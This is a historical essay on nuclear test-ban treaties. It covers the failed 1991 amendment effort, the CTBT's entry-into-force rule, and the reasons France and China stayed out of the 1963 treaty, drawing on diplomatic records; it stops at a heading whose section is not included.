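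In December the General Assembly backed the amendment effort by 110 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1991). The parties have never amended the treaty.

The conference may still have helped the campaign. UNIDIR says the possibility of another session gave Alatas and his colleagues useful leverage over the next few years, but it gives much more weight to events outside the treaty. The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1991, after large protests in Kazakhstan, home to its main test site. France stopped in April 1992. That October, President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a spending bill in which Congress had included a nine-month halt to American tests. Britain could veto amendments to the treaty, but the halt stopped its tests too, because it used the American site in Nevada,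 where it already had a device in a shaft.

### Forty-four ratifications instead of three

In August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a complete ban, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so they were the most likely to be able to build a bomb.

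The Soviet Union had sought a similar rule in the 1977 talks, insisting that a comprehensive treaty wait for France and China. Such a rule assures each government that it will not give up testing while a capable rival continues. It also lets any state whose participation is required delay the treaty for everyone else.

By 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, but it was still not in force. Nine of the 44 were missing:

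- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified.
- Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023, pointing to the American failure to ratify.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against, well short of the two thirds it needed. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* notes that the Senate had not defeated a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier.

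The 1963 treaty entered into force 66 days after it was signed. If its founders had waited for every state that could soon test, France and China could have blocked it indefinitely. But a short list of required ratifications helps only when the governments on it want the treaty. The 1996 treaty's stricter rule looks like a mistake by comparison, but even if that treaty had needed only the three founders of 1963, it would still not be in force, because the United States has not ratified it.

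The delay has done less damage than might be expected for a treaty that is not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only states known to have tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature, although the United States has accused Russia of secretly carrying out very small tests. About nine tenths of the planned monitoring stations already work. The main thing missing is on-site inspection, which cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

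### Arguments for and against the veto

The argument for the founders' veto is that the treaty depended on the founders more than on anyone else. Without a veto, a majority made up largely of states with no tests to give up could have ordered the United States and Britain to stop testing underground. The Senate would have been unlikely to approve a treaty that let other governments cancel the underground programme Kennedy had promised his military chiefs. If the United States had joined anyway and lost such a vote in 1991, it could have withdrawn on three months' notice and been free to test in the atmosphere again.

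The objection to this arrangement is that later members accepted rules they could not change, partly in return for a promise of further negotiations that they could not enforce. The promise is in the preamble, which the American government says creates no legal commitment, according to UNIDIR's guide. When later members tried to put the promise into the articles, two founders stopped them. Threatening to leave would not have helped them much either. Every other party would have to expect new fallout if the United States withdrew, but few governments would change their plans over the withdrawal of a country like Peru.

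The first argument seems stronger where an amendment would restrict the founders. A ban on underground tests would not have stopped American testing if the United States rejected it, so the veto in 1991 denied the other members a legal victory more than an actual halt. The argument does not explain why the founders, with 57 other votes, should be able to impose an amendment on members that reject it. Members are more equal under the 1996 treaty, because any party can defeat an amendment by voting against it at a conference.

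## Why did France refuse to join?

France exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960 but still had no hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1963. The treaty would have banned the tests it was planning for one. President Charles de Gaulle announced at a press conference on 29 July, four days after the negotiators initialled the text, that France would not sign. He objected that the ban left the existing arsenals untouched. President Kennedy had just hinted in a private letter that American help might replace French tests, but the Americans expected something in return that de Gaulle did not want to give.

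### A programme three years old

Pierre Mendès France's government launched the French nuclear weapons programme in 1954, and in April 1958, shortly before de Gaulle returned to power, ministers set 1960 as the deadline for a first test. De Gaulle gave the programme a larger purpose, national independence. In the conference proceedings *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (CEA - Fondation Charles de Gaulle, 2025), the historian Georges-Henri Soutou finds that French leaders have tied the bomb firmly to that independence since 1958. Another contributor, Jenny Raflik-Grenouilleau, describes the guiding idea of the period as the belief that a country can share neither the risk of nuclear war nor the decision to use the weapon.

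Pierre Messmer, de Gaulle's defence minister at the time, explained in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that independence, for de Gaulle, meant that each country commanded its own armed forces. NATO's integrated command did not fit this idea, and in June 1963 France withdrew its Atlantic fleet from it.

By then France had carried out only eight nuclear tests. The French atomic energy commission, CEA (2026), lists four explosions in the air at Reggane in 1960 and 1961 and thirteen in tunnels at In Ecker from 1961 to 1966, both in the Algerian Sahara. After de Gaulle's press conference, Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain and the United States had the bomb and "France has not", according to an Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily (1963). He was roughly right if having the bomb means having a force ready to use it, since the French nuclear bomber force did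 not go on alert until 1964.

### Could France have tested underground?

The treaty allowed underground tests, and France was already carrying them out, so it could have signed and gone on improving its fission bombs. A hydrogen bomb was harder. It uses a fission explosion to set off a second stage that can be many times more powerful, and a bigger explosion needs more rock above it. American engineers came to use a minimum depth of roughly

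*d* = 120 × *Y*^(1/3)

where *d* is in metres and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A 20-kiloton test therefore needs about 330 metres of rock, and a one-megaton test about 1,200. The French were digging tunnels into a mountain, which limited the rock they could put above a bomb. Even a smaller test could go wrong. On 1 May 1962 an explosion at In Ecker, code-named Béryl, blew a radioactive cloud out of the mountain and over the spectators, who included Messmer.

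France was also about to lose its test ranges in the Sahara. Algeria became independent in July 1962, and the Évian accords, which had ended the war there, let France use the ranges for only a few more years. On 27 July 1962, a year before the Moscow talks ended, the French defence council decided to build a new range in Polynesia, in the South Pacific, where France planned to test in the atmosphere.

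France could therefore have used underground tests for the weapons it already had, but developing a hydrogen bomb that way would have been slow and uncertain, though not impossible. France did move all its tests underground in 1975, but it had already exploded its first hydrogen bomb in the air in 1968.

At first, the ban would have barely restricted French testing. In October 1963 the French foreign ministry told its embassies that the Pacific range would not be usable for several years and that the Saharan tests would be underground. France could have signed, kept testing in the Sahara, and withdrawn with three months' notice when the Pacific range was ready. But withdrawing from a popular treaty to test would probably have looked worse than never joining, and signing would have made the spending in Polynesia hard to explain.

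### De Gaulle's case against the treaty

De Gaulle said on 29 July that the Moscow agreement had not lifted the atomic threat, because none of its signatories had given up the use of nuclear weapons. He said France would not acquire any if the Americans and Russians one day destroyed and prohibited theirs, but until then it had to build its own or lose its security and independence. He was sarcastic about the treaty itself, calling it so harmless that it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us", as translated in Time's *Cold War*.

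He also announced that France would propose a conference before the end of the year on practical disarmament, such as dismantling the missiles and aircraft that deliver nuclear weapons. According to Time, he had four powers in mind and knew there was almost no chance they would agree to it soon.

The foreign ministry gave a fuller version of the argument in a circular to every French embassy, *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (Ministère des Affaires étrangères, 1963). The ministry argued that the treaty did not destroy, limit or control any category of weapon. It let the nuclear powers improve their weapons through underground tests and enlarge their stocks, although the Americans already admitted to having "tens of thousands" of warheads. Washington and Moscow had tested so much that they could safely stop testing in the atmosphere, but France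 could not, and its government considered it a duty to have the modern weapons that other countries had.

The ministry preferred the plan that France had put to the United Nations in 1959. Under that plan, governments would first eliminate delivery vehicles, because warhead stocks had grown too large for anyone to be sure of finding them all. They would also convert substantial amounts of bomb material to peaceful use.

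Much of this was true. The treaty destroyed no weapons, and the United States had insisted on its freedom to test underground. But the ministry said that the nuclear powers could go on enlarging their arsenals and then, oddly, that the treaty would freeze those arsenals at their present level. It probably meant that the treaty would freeze the ranking, with France at the bottom. De Gaulle made a similar complaint when he later mocked the states that had signed. Time's *France* quotes him as saying that they lacked the means to test, so asking them not to test was "a little bit like asking someone not to swim across the Channel".

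The French case was weakest on fallout, because a ban on atmospheric tests protects people from radioactive debris even if it removes no warheads. The ministry answered that the French programme was small, comparable at most to Britain's, and that France would take careful precautions. It pointed out that 30,000 French nationals lived in Polynesia, and that an Australian town, Watson, lay only about 100 kilometres from the British test site at Maralinga. These points might show that France was no worse than Britain had been, but not that the tests were harmless.

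The circular was meant to help diplomats answer critics, so it is not the best evidence of what French leaders believed, but the objection was not new. In July 1961 the foreign minister, Couve de Murville (1961), told his ambassador in Washington that France could not consider stopping tests without decisive measures to convert existing stocks to peaceful purposes. In March 1963, four months before the Moscow talks, the French Foreign Ministry (1963) again held that a halt to testing was not really disarmament, since it did not reduce stocks of bombs or bomb material.

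### The hint of American help

Kennedy knew that France would want something in return for giving up tests. According to the State Department's record, on 14 June 1963 he instructed Charles Bohlen, his ambassador in Paris, to tell Couve de Murville that any agreement would have to take account of "the needs of France". Couve found the phrase interesting, and Bohlen told him that he personally took it to mean that Washington would discuss help if France gave up technical advances by joining.

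Averell Harriman reported that at their lunch in London on 12 July, Macmillan also accepted that France would join only under some special arrangement, and volunteered to arrange it himself. He was an awkward choice because in January de Gaulle had vetoed Britain's entry into the European Common Market and rejected an American offer of Polaris missiles. Kennedy had made that offer after agreeing to sell Polaris missiles to Macmillan at Nassau in December 1962. Britain was to assign its Polaris force to NATO, except when supreme national interests were at stake, and Kennedy offered France similar terms.

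John McCone, the director of the CIA, wanted to act before de Gaulle's press conference because he feared that de Gaulle would take a position there that he could not later abandon without embarrassment. McCone suggested bypassing the diplomats and reaching de Gaulle through Gaston Palewski, the French minister for atomic energy. In a note that the State Department later published, McCone wrote that Dean Rusk was "unresponsive" and that George Ball had "a pretty stiff neck" about the French.

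On 22 July, Ball sent Kennedy a twelve-page memorandum objecting to an offer to help France. As he understood the case for the offer, France would give up testing only if it received the knowledge that tests would provide, and the Soviet Union might use a French test as an excuse to leave the treaty. It also seemed unfair to deny France what Britain had received.

Ball, in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, disputed the danger to the treaty. Moscow clearly wanted the agreement, so it was unlikely to give it up over a French bomb that did not frighten it. If so, the United States would be paying a high price to avoid a small risk. Ball expected several costs:

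- West Germany would see France gain American secrets while it was itself being asked to sign away the right to test, and might come to resent its inferior status.
- Other allies would conclude that the way to handle the Americans was "to be beastly to them".
- China would press the Soviet Union for similar help.
- Poorer countries would think it hypocritical to ban tests in order to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while helping another country to get them.

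Ball's last objection was about de Gaulle's purpose. De Gaulle wanted a nuclear force he could use when Washington chose not to use its own. Ball thought he wanted it mainly to frustrate American policy, and that the United States had no interest in speeding up the force's development.

If Kennedy insisted on an offer, Ball wanted him to say at once that France must in return commit its nuclear force to NATO at least as firmly as Britain had. He called the draft a "come-on" letter that might make de Gaulle gentler on 29 July but would make him angrier when he discovered the conditions. Ball preferred to wait, because once most of the world had signed, France's objections would attract less attention and its European neighbours and former African colonies would press it to join.

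### How vague should the letter be?

On 23 July Bohlen also complained of the letter's "fuzziness" and worried that the French might later hold Washington to it if the help turned out to be narrow. Kennedy and his advisers decided that afternoon not to make the letter more precise, according to the State Department.

They had probably already made it vaguer. The draft that Ball criticised spoke of ways in which "the necessary technical information could be made available for your program". In the final version, *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy offered only to explore "alternatives which might make French testing in these three environments unnecessary". He no longer offered technical information, and he did not mention NATO. He asked de Gaulle not to decide early, so that the three Western governments could discuss the matter. He also flattered de Gaulle a little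 by saying that the split between Moscow and Beijing could lead to developments de Gaulle had long foreseen.

Kennedy also removed a sentence about not dismaying the allies. McGeorge Bundy explained to Macmillan's private secretary, Philip de Zulueta, that mentioning the allies would be "a red rag to the General", de Gaulle. So the Americans consulted the British about the wording, although the offer depended on American secrets.

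Kennedy's letter reached de Gaulle's office on 25 July, the day the negotiators initialled the treaty. On 1 August Kennedy told reporters that the only response he had received was de Gaulle's press conference. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reported him as saying that France now counted as a nuclear power under the US Atomic Energy Act, which allowed him to share secret information with it. Until then only Britain had received such information. But he tied any help to how the West organised its defence, and acknowledged that de Gaulle saw NATO differently.

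A week later Ball wrote a second memorandum against a nuclear offer. In *Memorandum from Under Secretary of State George W. Ball to President Kennedy*, Ball (1963) argued that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, and that help on those terms would damage American interests in Europe.

The attempt seems to have failed because the Americans wanted the French nuclear force tied to NATO, while de Gaulle was building it so that France would not depend on NATO. Clearer wording could have prevented a misunderstanding, but it would not have brought the two sides' terms closer.

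### Was the offer serious, and did it come too late?

Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to pursue it for seven weeks against the advice of Ball and David Bruce, his ambassador in London, and then to raise it in public. But he had not decided what information to give, so the letter was closer to an invitation to negotiate than to an offer. It would have been useful to him even if it only softened the press conference.

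Historians disagree about whether an earlier approach could have succeeded. Conroy, in *D'une république à l'autre*, argues that nuclear diplomacy between France and the United States stayed frozen from 1945 to 1969, despite changes in French politics. If he is right, Kennedy's approach would have failed even if it had come earlier. Other historians give more weight to French resentment that the United States agreed to share weapon secrets with Britain in the late 1950s but refused to share them with France, even after France's first test. They count this among the reasons France rejected the treaty.

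The British case gives some support to the second view. In 1958 Macmillan obtained American design information partly in return for joining a halt in testing, and Kennedy hinted at a similar bargain five years later. A French government before de Gaulle might have accepted it. By July 1963 France had its own bomb and was building a new test range, and its president had already refused Polaris. Britain was also in a stronger position when it stopped testing, because it had already tested a hydrogen bomb.

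### Would a seat in Moscow have changed the answer?

De Gaulle's stated objection to the test ban was about its content. He also complained about being left out, but Time's account shows that this complaint was about the proposed non-aggression pact. He said that France would accept no deal that others made "above her head", and he recalled the Yalta conference of 1945, where the Americans, British and Soviets had discussed Europe's future without him.

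He probably connected the two grievances. On 27 July Bohlen warned in his *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* of a strong tendency in France to believe that the Americans would settle their differences with Moscow even at Europe's expense. A treaty drafted by the same three governments could only strengthen that suspicion.

France had settled its policy on testing well before it was left out of the Moscow talks. At a press conference in April 1961, de Gaulle reaffirmed that France would continue its tests in the Sahara (*Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle*, 1961). In February 1962 he wrote to Macmillan that he approved of Britain's decision to let the Americans test at Christmas Island, and that France also intended to continue testing (copy sent by Couve de Murville, 1962). De Gaulle also left France's seat empty at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee,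 which opened in Geneva a month later.

France left its seat on the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee empty, so a seat alone was not enough to bring it into test ban talks. But de Gaulle might well have gone to Moscow if Kennedy and Khrushchev had invited him as an equal. Fourteen of the committee's eighteen members had never tested a nuclear weapon, whereas the conference he proposed in July 1963 was for the four powers that had.

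Even if France had joined the talks in Moscow, de Gaulle would probably not have signed the treaty written there. A French delegate would have proposed dismantling missiles and bombers, which neither Washington nor Moscow was ready to discuss seriously, and France still had a hydrogen bomb to test. To win de Gaulle over, the other powers would have had to give France the results of tests it had not made, without asking for control over its weapons. If France had remained a founder, as in Khrushchev's first draft, de Gaulle's refusal would have stopped the ban for everyone.

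## Why did China refuse to join?

China was less than fifteen months from its first nuclear test when negotiators in Moscow initialled the treaty on 25 July 1963, and the treaty would have forbidden that test. The Chinese government objected more broadly that a few nuclear powers wanted to keep the bomb to themselves, and it called for a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. American documents support much of this accusation, at least as it applies to the United States. They also show that President Kennedy hoped for Soviet help against the Chinese programme, and that Khrushchev would not discuss it.

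### The programme and the broken promise

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale effort to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over Quemoy and Matsu, islands near the Chinese coast. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that he did not expect to match the American arsenal but thought even a few bombs would raise China's standing. A second crisis in 1958 and American nuclear weapons on Taiwan convinced him he had been right.

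The Soviet Union at first helped China's nuclear weapons program. In October 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb, and it helped plan a complex for making plutonium. But in June 1959, four years before the treaty, it told Beijing that it would not hand over the sample, giving the test-ban talks in Geneva as a reason. None of the key components for the plutonium complex had arrived when Soviet aid ended.

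The State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, an intelligence estimate of 24 July 1963, concluded that China had used Soviet help to start a more ambitious weapons programme in the late 1950s than American analysts had thought likely. The Soviet Union had also supplied a research reactor near Beijing. But Gromyko told Kennedy in October 1963 that the Soviet Union "did not give anything to the Chinese".

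China then took the harder route to a bomb, through enriched uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs, and a weapon takes about 90 per cent. The plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, separated the two kinds in this way:

1. Chemists turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride.
2. Compressors push the gas through a porous barrier. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they pass through a little faster.
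3. One barrier raises the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest by at most about 0.4 per cent, so the gas has to pass through thousands of them in turn.

American officials thought the Lanzhou building could hold about 1,800 enrichment stages, but making weapons-grade uranium took about 4,000. An American paper in the National Security Archive put the start of production there in 1966 at the earliest. But Burr and Richelson write that by mid-1963 the plant was only months from producing enough uranium for a bomb.

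The analysts expected China to use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had for their first bombs. When a U-2 spy plane photographed a nuclear plant at Baotou in March 1963, they mistook it for a plutonium reactor, partly because it looked like a French one. On that basis they estimated that China could test in early 1964 but was more likely to test later that year or in 1965. This estimate was about right, although they were mistaken about both the material and the plant.

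### Two negotiations in Moscow

While Harriman was negotiating with Gromyko, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was also in Moscow, arguing with the Soviet Communist Party about how Communist states should deal with the West. Khrushchev held that Communist states could live in peace with capitalist countries and compete with them economically. The Chinese leaders thought he was giving up on revolution to please the Americans. The CIA's *A Checklist for the Sino-Soviet Talks* said that the Chinese seemed eager for the debate and confident that they had the better case, "as indeed they do, by the book".

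The two sets of talks overlapped closely:

| 1963 | Moscow and Beijing | The test ban |
|---|---|---|
| June | On 15 June the Chinese ambassador delivers a long letter attacking Soviet policy | On 10 June Kennedy announces the Moscow talks |
| Early July | Party talks begin on 5 July | On 2 July Khrushchev accepts a three-environment ban |
| Mid-July | On 14 July the Soviet party publishes an open letter against the Chinese | Talks open on 15 July |
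| Late July | Party talks break up on 20 July | Negotiators initial the treaty on 25 July |
| 31 July | China denounces the treaty | |

The delivery date of the June letter comes from *Peking Review* (1963), China's English-language weekly, and the date of the open letter comes from *Two major Soviet statements on China* (Crosscurrents Press, 1963). The opening date of the party talks is the planned date given in the CIA's *Bi-Weekly Propaganda Guidance* (1963).

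Burr and Richelson suggest that Deng's delegation may have broken off its talks in Moscow because Harriman was there. Mao greeted the delegation on its return, and the crowd shouted "Persevere in revolution, oppose capitulation!", according to Taiwan Today, a Taipei magazine that opposed him.

The Chinese press drew attention to the good humour at the other talks. *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, printed a photograph of Khrushchev embracing Harriman. After the signing on 5 August, the official news agency reported that a Kremlin band had begun playing George Gershwin's "Love Walked In" as Khrushchev entered with Rusk and Lord Home. These details come from the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963).

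### The statement of 31 July

China called the treaty a "dirty fraud" in its government statement and said joining was unthinkable. It argued that the ban left the United States free to make, move and use nuclear weapons and to improve them through underground tests, while restricting countries that had none.

Moscow had recently said much the same. In August 1962 Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the Geneva committee that a partial ban would give the West a one-sided military advantage because it "legalized" underground tests. Khrushchev had made similar remarks in September 1961. The Chinese press reprinted both statements. *People's Daily* added that even after agreeing to the Moscow talks, the Soviet government had formally told Beijing that the Western position could not be a basis for agreement. The newspaper is the only source for this claim, but if true, it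 would help explain why the Chinese spoke of betrayal.

The Soviet government replied on 3 August that science was moving fast and "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today". This answer was weak because, although seismology had improved since 1962, the treaty left underground tests legal and they were still useful to the United States. The main change since 1962 was in Khrushchev's aims.

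China also objected to depending on the Soviet Union for protection. Moscow said that its nuclear weapons shielded all the socialist countries, including China. At a conference against nuclear weapons in Hiroshima on 5 August, the Soviet delegate Yuri Zhukov claimed that Soviet weapons had saved China from attack more than once. The Chinese delegate called this an insult to his people. The broken promise of 1959 gave Beijing good reason to doubt Soviet protection, and therefore to want its own bomb.

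China's remaining complaint was that a few nuclear powers had decided the question themselves. Wang Bingnan, the Chinese ambassador to Poland, raised this with his American counterpart, John Cabot, in Warsaw two days after the treaty was signed. The two governments talked there because they had no diplomatic relations. Wang said that no major international problem could now be settled without China, and he objected to a speech in which Kennedy had sorted countries into "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible". Cabot reported the meeting in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963).

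### A conference to abolish the bomb

On 2 August Prime Minister Zhou Enlai wrote to the world's heads of government with a counter-proposal, which Peking Review (1963) printed in full. All countries would promise not to use, make, test, store, import or export nuclear weapons. They would destroy the existing ones, along with the missiles and aircraft that carried them, and close the laboratories that developed them. A conference of all heads of government would discuss this goal and four measures to take first:

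- Countries would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept abroad.
- Four regions would become nuclear-weapon-free zones: Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific zone that included the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.
- No country would trade in nuclear weapons or the technical data for making them.
- All nuclear tests would stop, including those underground.

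Like de Gaulle, Zhou complained that the treaty did nothing about existing arsenals. But de Gaulle wanted a conference of the four nuclear powers, while Zhou wanted one of all governments, which would have given China a place without the four having to admit it to their group.

The plan had two large weaknesses. It had no provision for checking compliance, although inspection had been the main obstacle to a comprehensive ban for five years. Cabot told Wang that general disarmament was impossible without verification. Its first measure would also have applied mostly to the United States, which had bases all around China. Wang made this clearer in Warsaw when he handed over a draft joint announcement, under which the two governments would propose the Asian and Pacific zone and the United States would withdraw every base from the areas around China.

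American officials dismissed Zhou's plan as "sweeping and unrealistic", and the Soviet government called it propaganda. The CIA's analysts thought it showed how much Beijing feared being alone in opposing a popular treaty. That seems right, but the grievance behind the plan was real. Wang listed American nuclear-armed forces in South Korea and Taiwan, as well as aircraft carriers and submarines in the Pacific, and the treaty would not have required the United States to move any of them.

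China probably would not have signed a treaty that banned underground tests too. Such a ban would have removed its complaint about American underground tests, but it would also have taken away China's last legal way to test a weapon. China had protested bitterly in 1962 when Moscow began discussing a non-proliferation agreement with Washington, and it warned the Soviet government not to sign away China's right to make nuclear weapons. Its own proposal combined a halt to testing with disarmament by the other nuclear powers.

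### How true was the charge of monopoly?

Kennedy's private remarks are the best evidence for the Chinese view. On 22 January 1963 he told the National Security Council that "our primary purpose" in the test-ban talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. He expected the Chinese to be America's main antagonists from the late 1960s, and said that a treaty without them would not be very meaningful. On 10 January McGeorge Bundy had told the director of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable".

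Harriman made a similar argument to Khrushchev at their first meeting on 15 July, saying his government believed that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. If so, a country that had not yet tested would give up the bomb by joining, while the founders would keep theirs. But a new nuclear power could in principle test underground, and Burr and Montford report that some of Kennedy's advisers doubted whether an atmospheric ban could check the spread of weapons but "believed it was worth a try".

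American officials also treated France and China differently. In February 1963 analysts at the US disarmament agency discussed a withdrawal clause that would come into effect only after two or three years. One attraction was that France could "finish testing before the Chinese really got started". In July, Kennedy hinted to de Gaulle that American help might replace French tests, an offer he was very unlikely to make to Mao.

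Other evidence does not fit a plan to single out China. Kennedy's public warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s covered friends as well as enemies. In 1961 George McGhee, a State Department planner, proposed encouraging or even helping India to test a bomb before China did. Rusk refused, saying this "would start us down a jungle path from which I see no exit". Moscow worried more about a West German bomb than a Chinese one.

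"Monopoly" fairly describes what Kennedy wanted, if it means a small group of nuclear powers with no new members. It describes the treaty less well, because the treaty does not forbid its parties from building nuclear weapons and binds only the governments that joined. The Chinese statement also gave little weight to fallout, the main reason so many countries without nuclear ambitions welcomed the ban.

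### Kennedy looks for a partner

*People's Daily* went further on 3 August and called the treaty "a U.S.-Soviet alliance against China pure and simple". The two countries had no such alliance, though Washington had tried for months to arrange something like one.

In a letter to Kennedy on 23 January, Harriman suggested that if Washington and Moscow agreed on a test ban, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", by threatening to destroy its facilities if necessary. In May, Bundy proposed a private exchange on the subject to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin instead complained about the multilateral force, an American plan for NATO ships with nuclear missiles, which would give West Germany some part in nuclear decisions.

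A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, then wrote a paper on "aborting" the Chinese programme. His options ranged from Soviet persuasion to joint American and Soviet air strikes. He thought Moscow would never agree unless the United States dropped or greatly changed the multilateral force. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the force, but Rusk objected that too many allies were already involved.

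Soon after Harriman arrived in Moscow, he received a message from Kennedy instructing him to find out whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent a Chinese bomb. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant force. The wording is vague, but Barber's paper and Harriman's letter show that officials were considering military action among other options.

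When Harriman asked to discuss what would happen after China's first nuclear explosion, Khrushchev declined, saying it was not useful to talk about what might happen somewhere. He thought his Chinese friends would come to see that the Soviet position on nuclear war was more realistic. He later argued that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because those who lacked such weapons "shouted the loudest".

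Khrushchev may have been sincere in playing down a Chinese bomb. He had done so in almost the same terms to an American official in September 1959, according to a paper in the National Security Archive. But he could hardly have said anything else. Deng had just accused him of siding with the capitalists, some of his colleagues disliked the quarrel with China, and planning with Harriman to attack a Communist country would have proved Deng right.

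On 15 August, a month after Kennedy's message to Harriman, the State Department denied that the United States and the Soviet Union were colluding to keep China from getting nuclear weapons (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*). The two countries had no such agreement, but only because Khrushchev had not wanted one.

### An invitation to China, or a weapon against it?

China could have joined at any time, even without American recognition, but did the founders want it to?

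Harriman wrote in telegram 195 of 18 July that he suspected Khrushchev wanted many countries to join the treaty so as to leave China "isolated if possible as the only nation refusing to cooperate", which would give Moscow "a trump card" against Beijing in the poorer countries. Harriman had also been proposing a separate agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the Soviets had dismissed the idea several times. He decided to play it down, partly because he expected them to respond by raising the multilateral force.

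Harriman's main source on whether China would join was Zhukov, the *Pravda* editor, who had told him a year earlier that world opinion would force China to join if the two superpowers agreed. When Harriman asked whether he still believed that, Zhukov said the pressure on Beijing, particularly from Africa, would be extremely great once every other country had joined.

This supports Harriman's theory less clearly than he suggested. Zhukov described pressure on China to join, while Harriman thought Khrushchev had given up on persuading China and wanted it left out. Soviet behaviour after the talks fits Harriman's account better. At the signing, Khrushchev pointed out that many states in Asia and Africa were ready to sign, and Soviet broadcasts dwelt on China's isolation. In October, Gromyko told Kennedy that a non-proliferation agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult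 and delicate".

There is also evidence that the invitation was sincere. Harriman had told Gromyko that Washington would not object if China joined. On 3 August the State Department instructed Cabot to urge the Chinese to reconsider, and Cabot told Wang that he regretted their decision. In January Kennedy had wanted to stop the Chinese bomb, and China's signature would have served that aim better than its refusal.

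But US officials had also considered coercing China into signing. In February 1963 Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs how "persuasion, pressure, or coercion" might induce China to sign a test ban. Their reply in April covered propaganda, sabotage, blockade, invasion by Chiang Kai-shek's forces and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open military force unrealistic because China might not honor a treaty it had signed under duress.

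The invitation seems to have been legally genuine, but few people expected China to accept it. Robert McNamara had told Kennedy in February that China was unlikely to sign. The three powers did not ask Beijing what terms it could accept, and Cabot was instructed to argue for the treaty only after China had rejected it. Opening the treaty to all states suited the three powers whether or not China joined, because China would have to either give up atmospheric tests or justify them to most of the world. France also stayed out, though, which made China look less isolated.

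Khrushchev's refusal to discuss China with Harriman is consistent with the isolation theory. He could let a hundred governments embarrass Beijing by signing a popular treaty, without damaging his own reputation by joining the United States in threats against China.

### From the refusal to the first test

North Korea, North Vietnam and Albania took China's side, and China and the Soviet Union continued their argument in public. On 15 August Beijing revealed that Moscow had broken a promise to give it a sample bomb. The Soviet government answered a few days later that China was not ready to make nuclear arms in quantity, and that "two or three bombs" would solve nothing and exhaust its economy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. China issued another statement on 1 September, and the Soviet government followed three weeks later with *A Reply to Peking* (1963).

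Without Soviet help, American officials kept looking for ways to stop the programme. On 31 July the Pentagon had asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack on it. In September Chiang Kai-shek's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, visited Washington and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy wondered whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, but his officials agreed to set up a joint group with Taiwan to study attacks on the nuclear sites.

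The Joint Chiefs finished their plan in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. Another planning paper in the National Security Archive considered using disarmament diplomacy to build a public case against Chinese nuclear production and testing, which could justify open American action. If the United States had done this, China would have been right to fear that the test ban would be turned against it.

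Bundy later described all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents show serious planning, but not a decision to attack. Robert Johnson, a State Department specialist on East Asia, had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. He expected that China would probably use a small arsenal only to deter an attack, because it would be within range of American weapons but unable to strike back at the United States. By late summer 1964, when American intelligence concluded that a test was near, President Johnson was facing an election and the Soviet government was still unwilling to help.

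The United States had also prepared for the publicity a Chinese test would bring. From 1962 it ran a partly covert propaganda campaign suggesting that the Chinese programme was behind schedule. Officials hoped that when China exploded a bomb, people in Asia would ask why it had taken so long.

China exploded its first bomb on a tower at Lop Nur, in its far west, on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. The Americans were startled to find that the bomb used enriched uranium. In a statement that day (Wilson Center, 1964), the Chinese government said that American nuclear threats had forced it to test and that it would not have needed the bomb if the world had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. It again called the 1963 treaty a fraud.

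China also promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. The next day Zhou wrote to the world's governments to propose his conference again, as NZPA-Reuter's *Appeal by China* (1964) reported. This time he suggested a smaller first step, a promise by countries that had nuclear weapons, or soon would, not to use them, but the conference never met.

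## What did the treaty achieve with France and China outside it?

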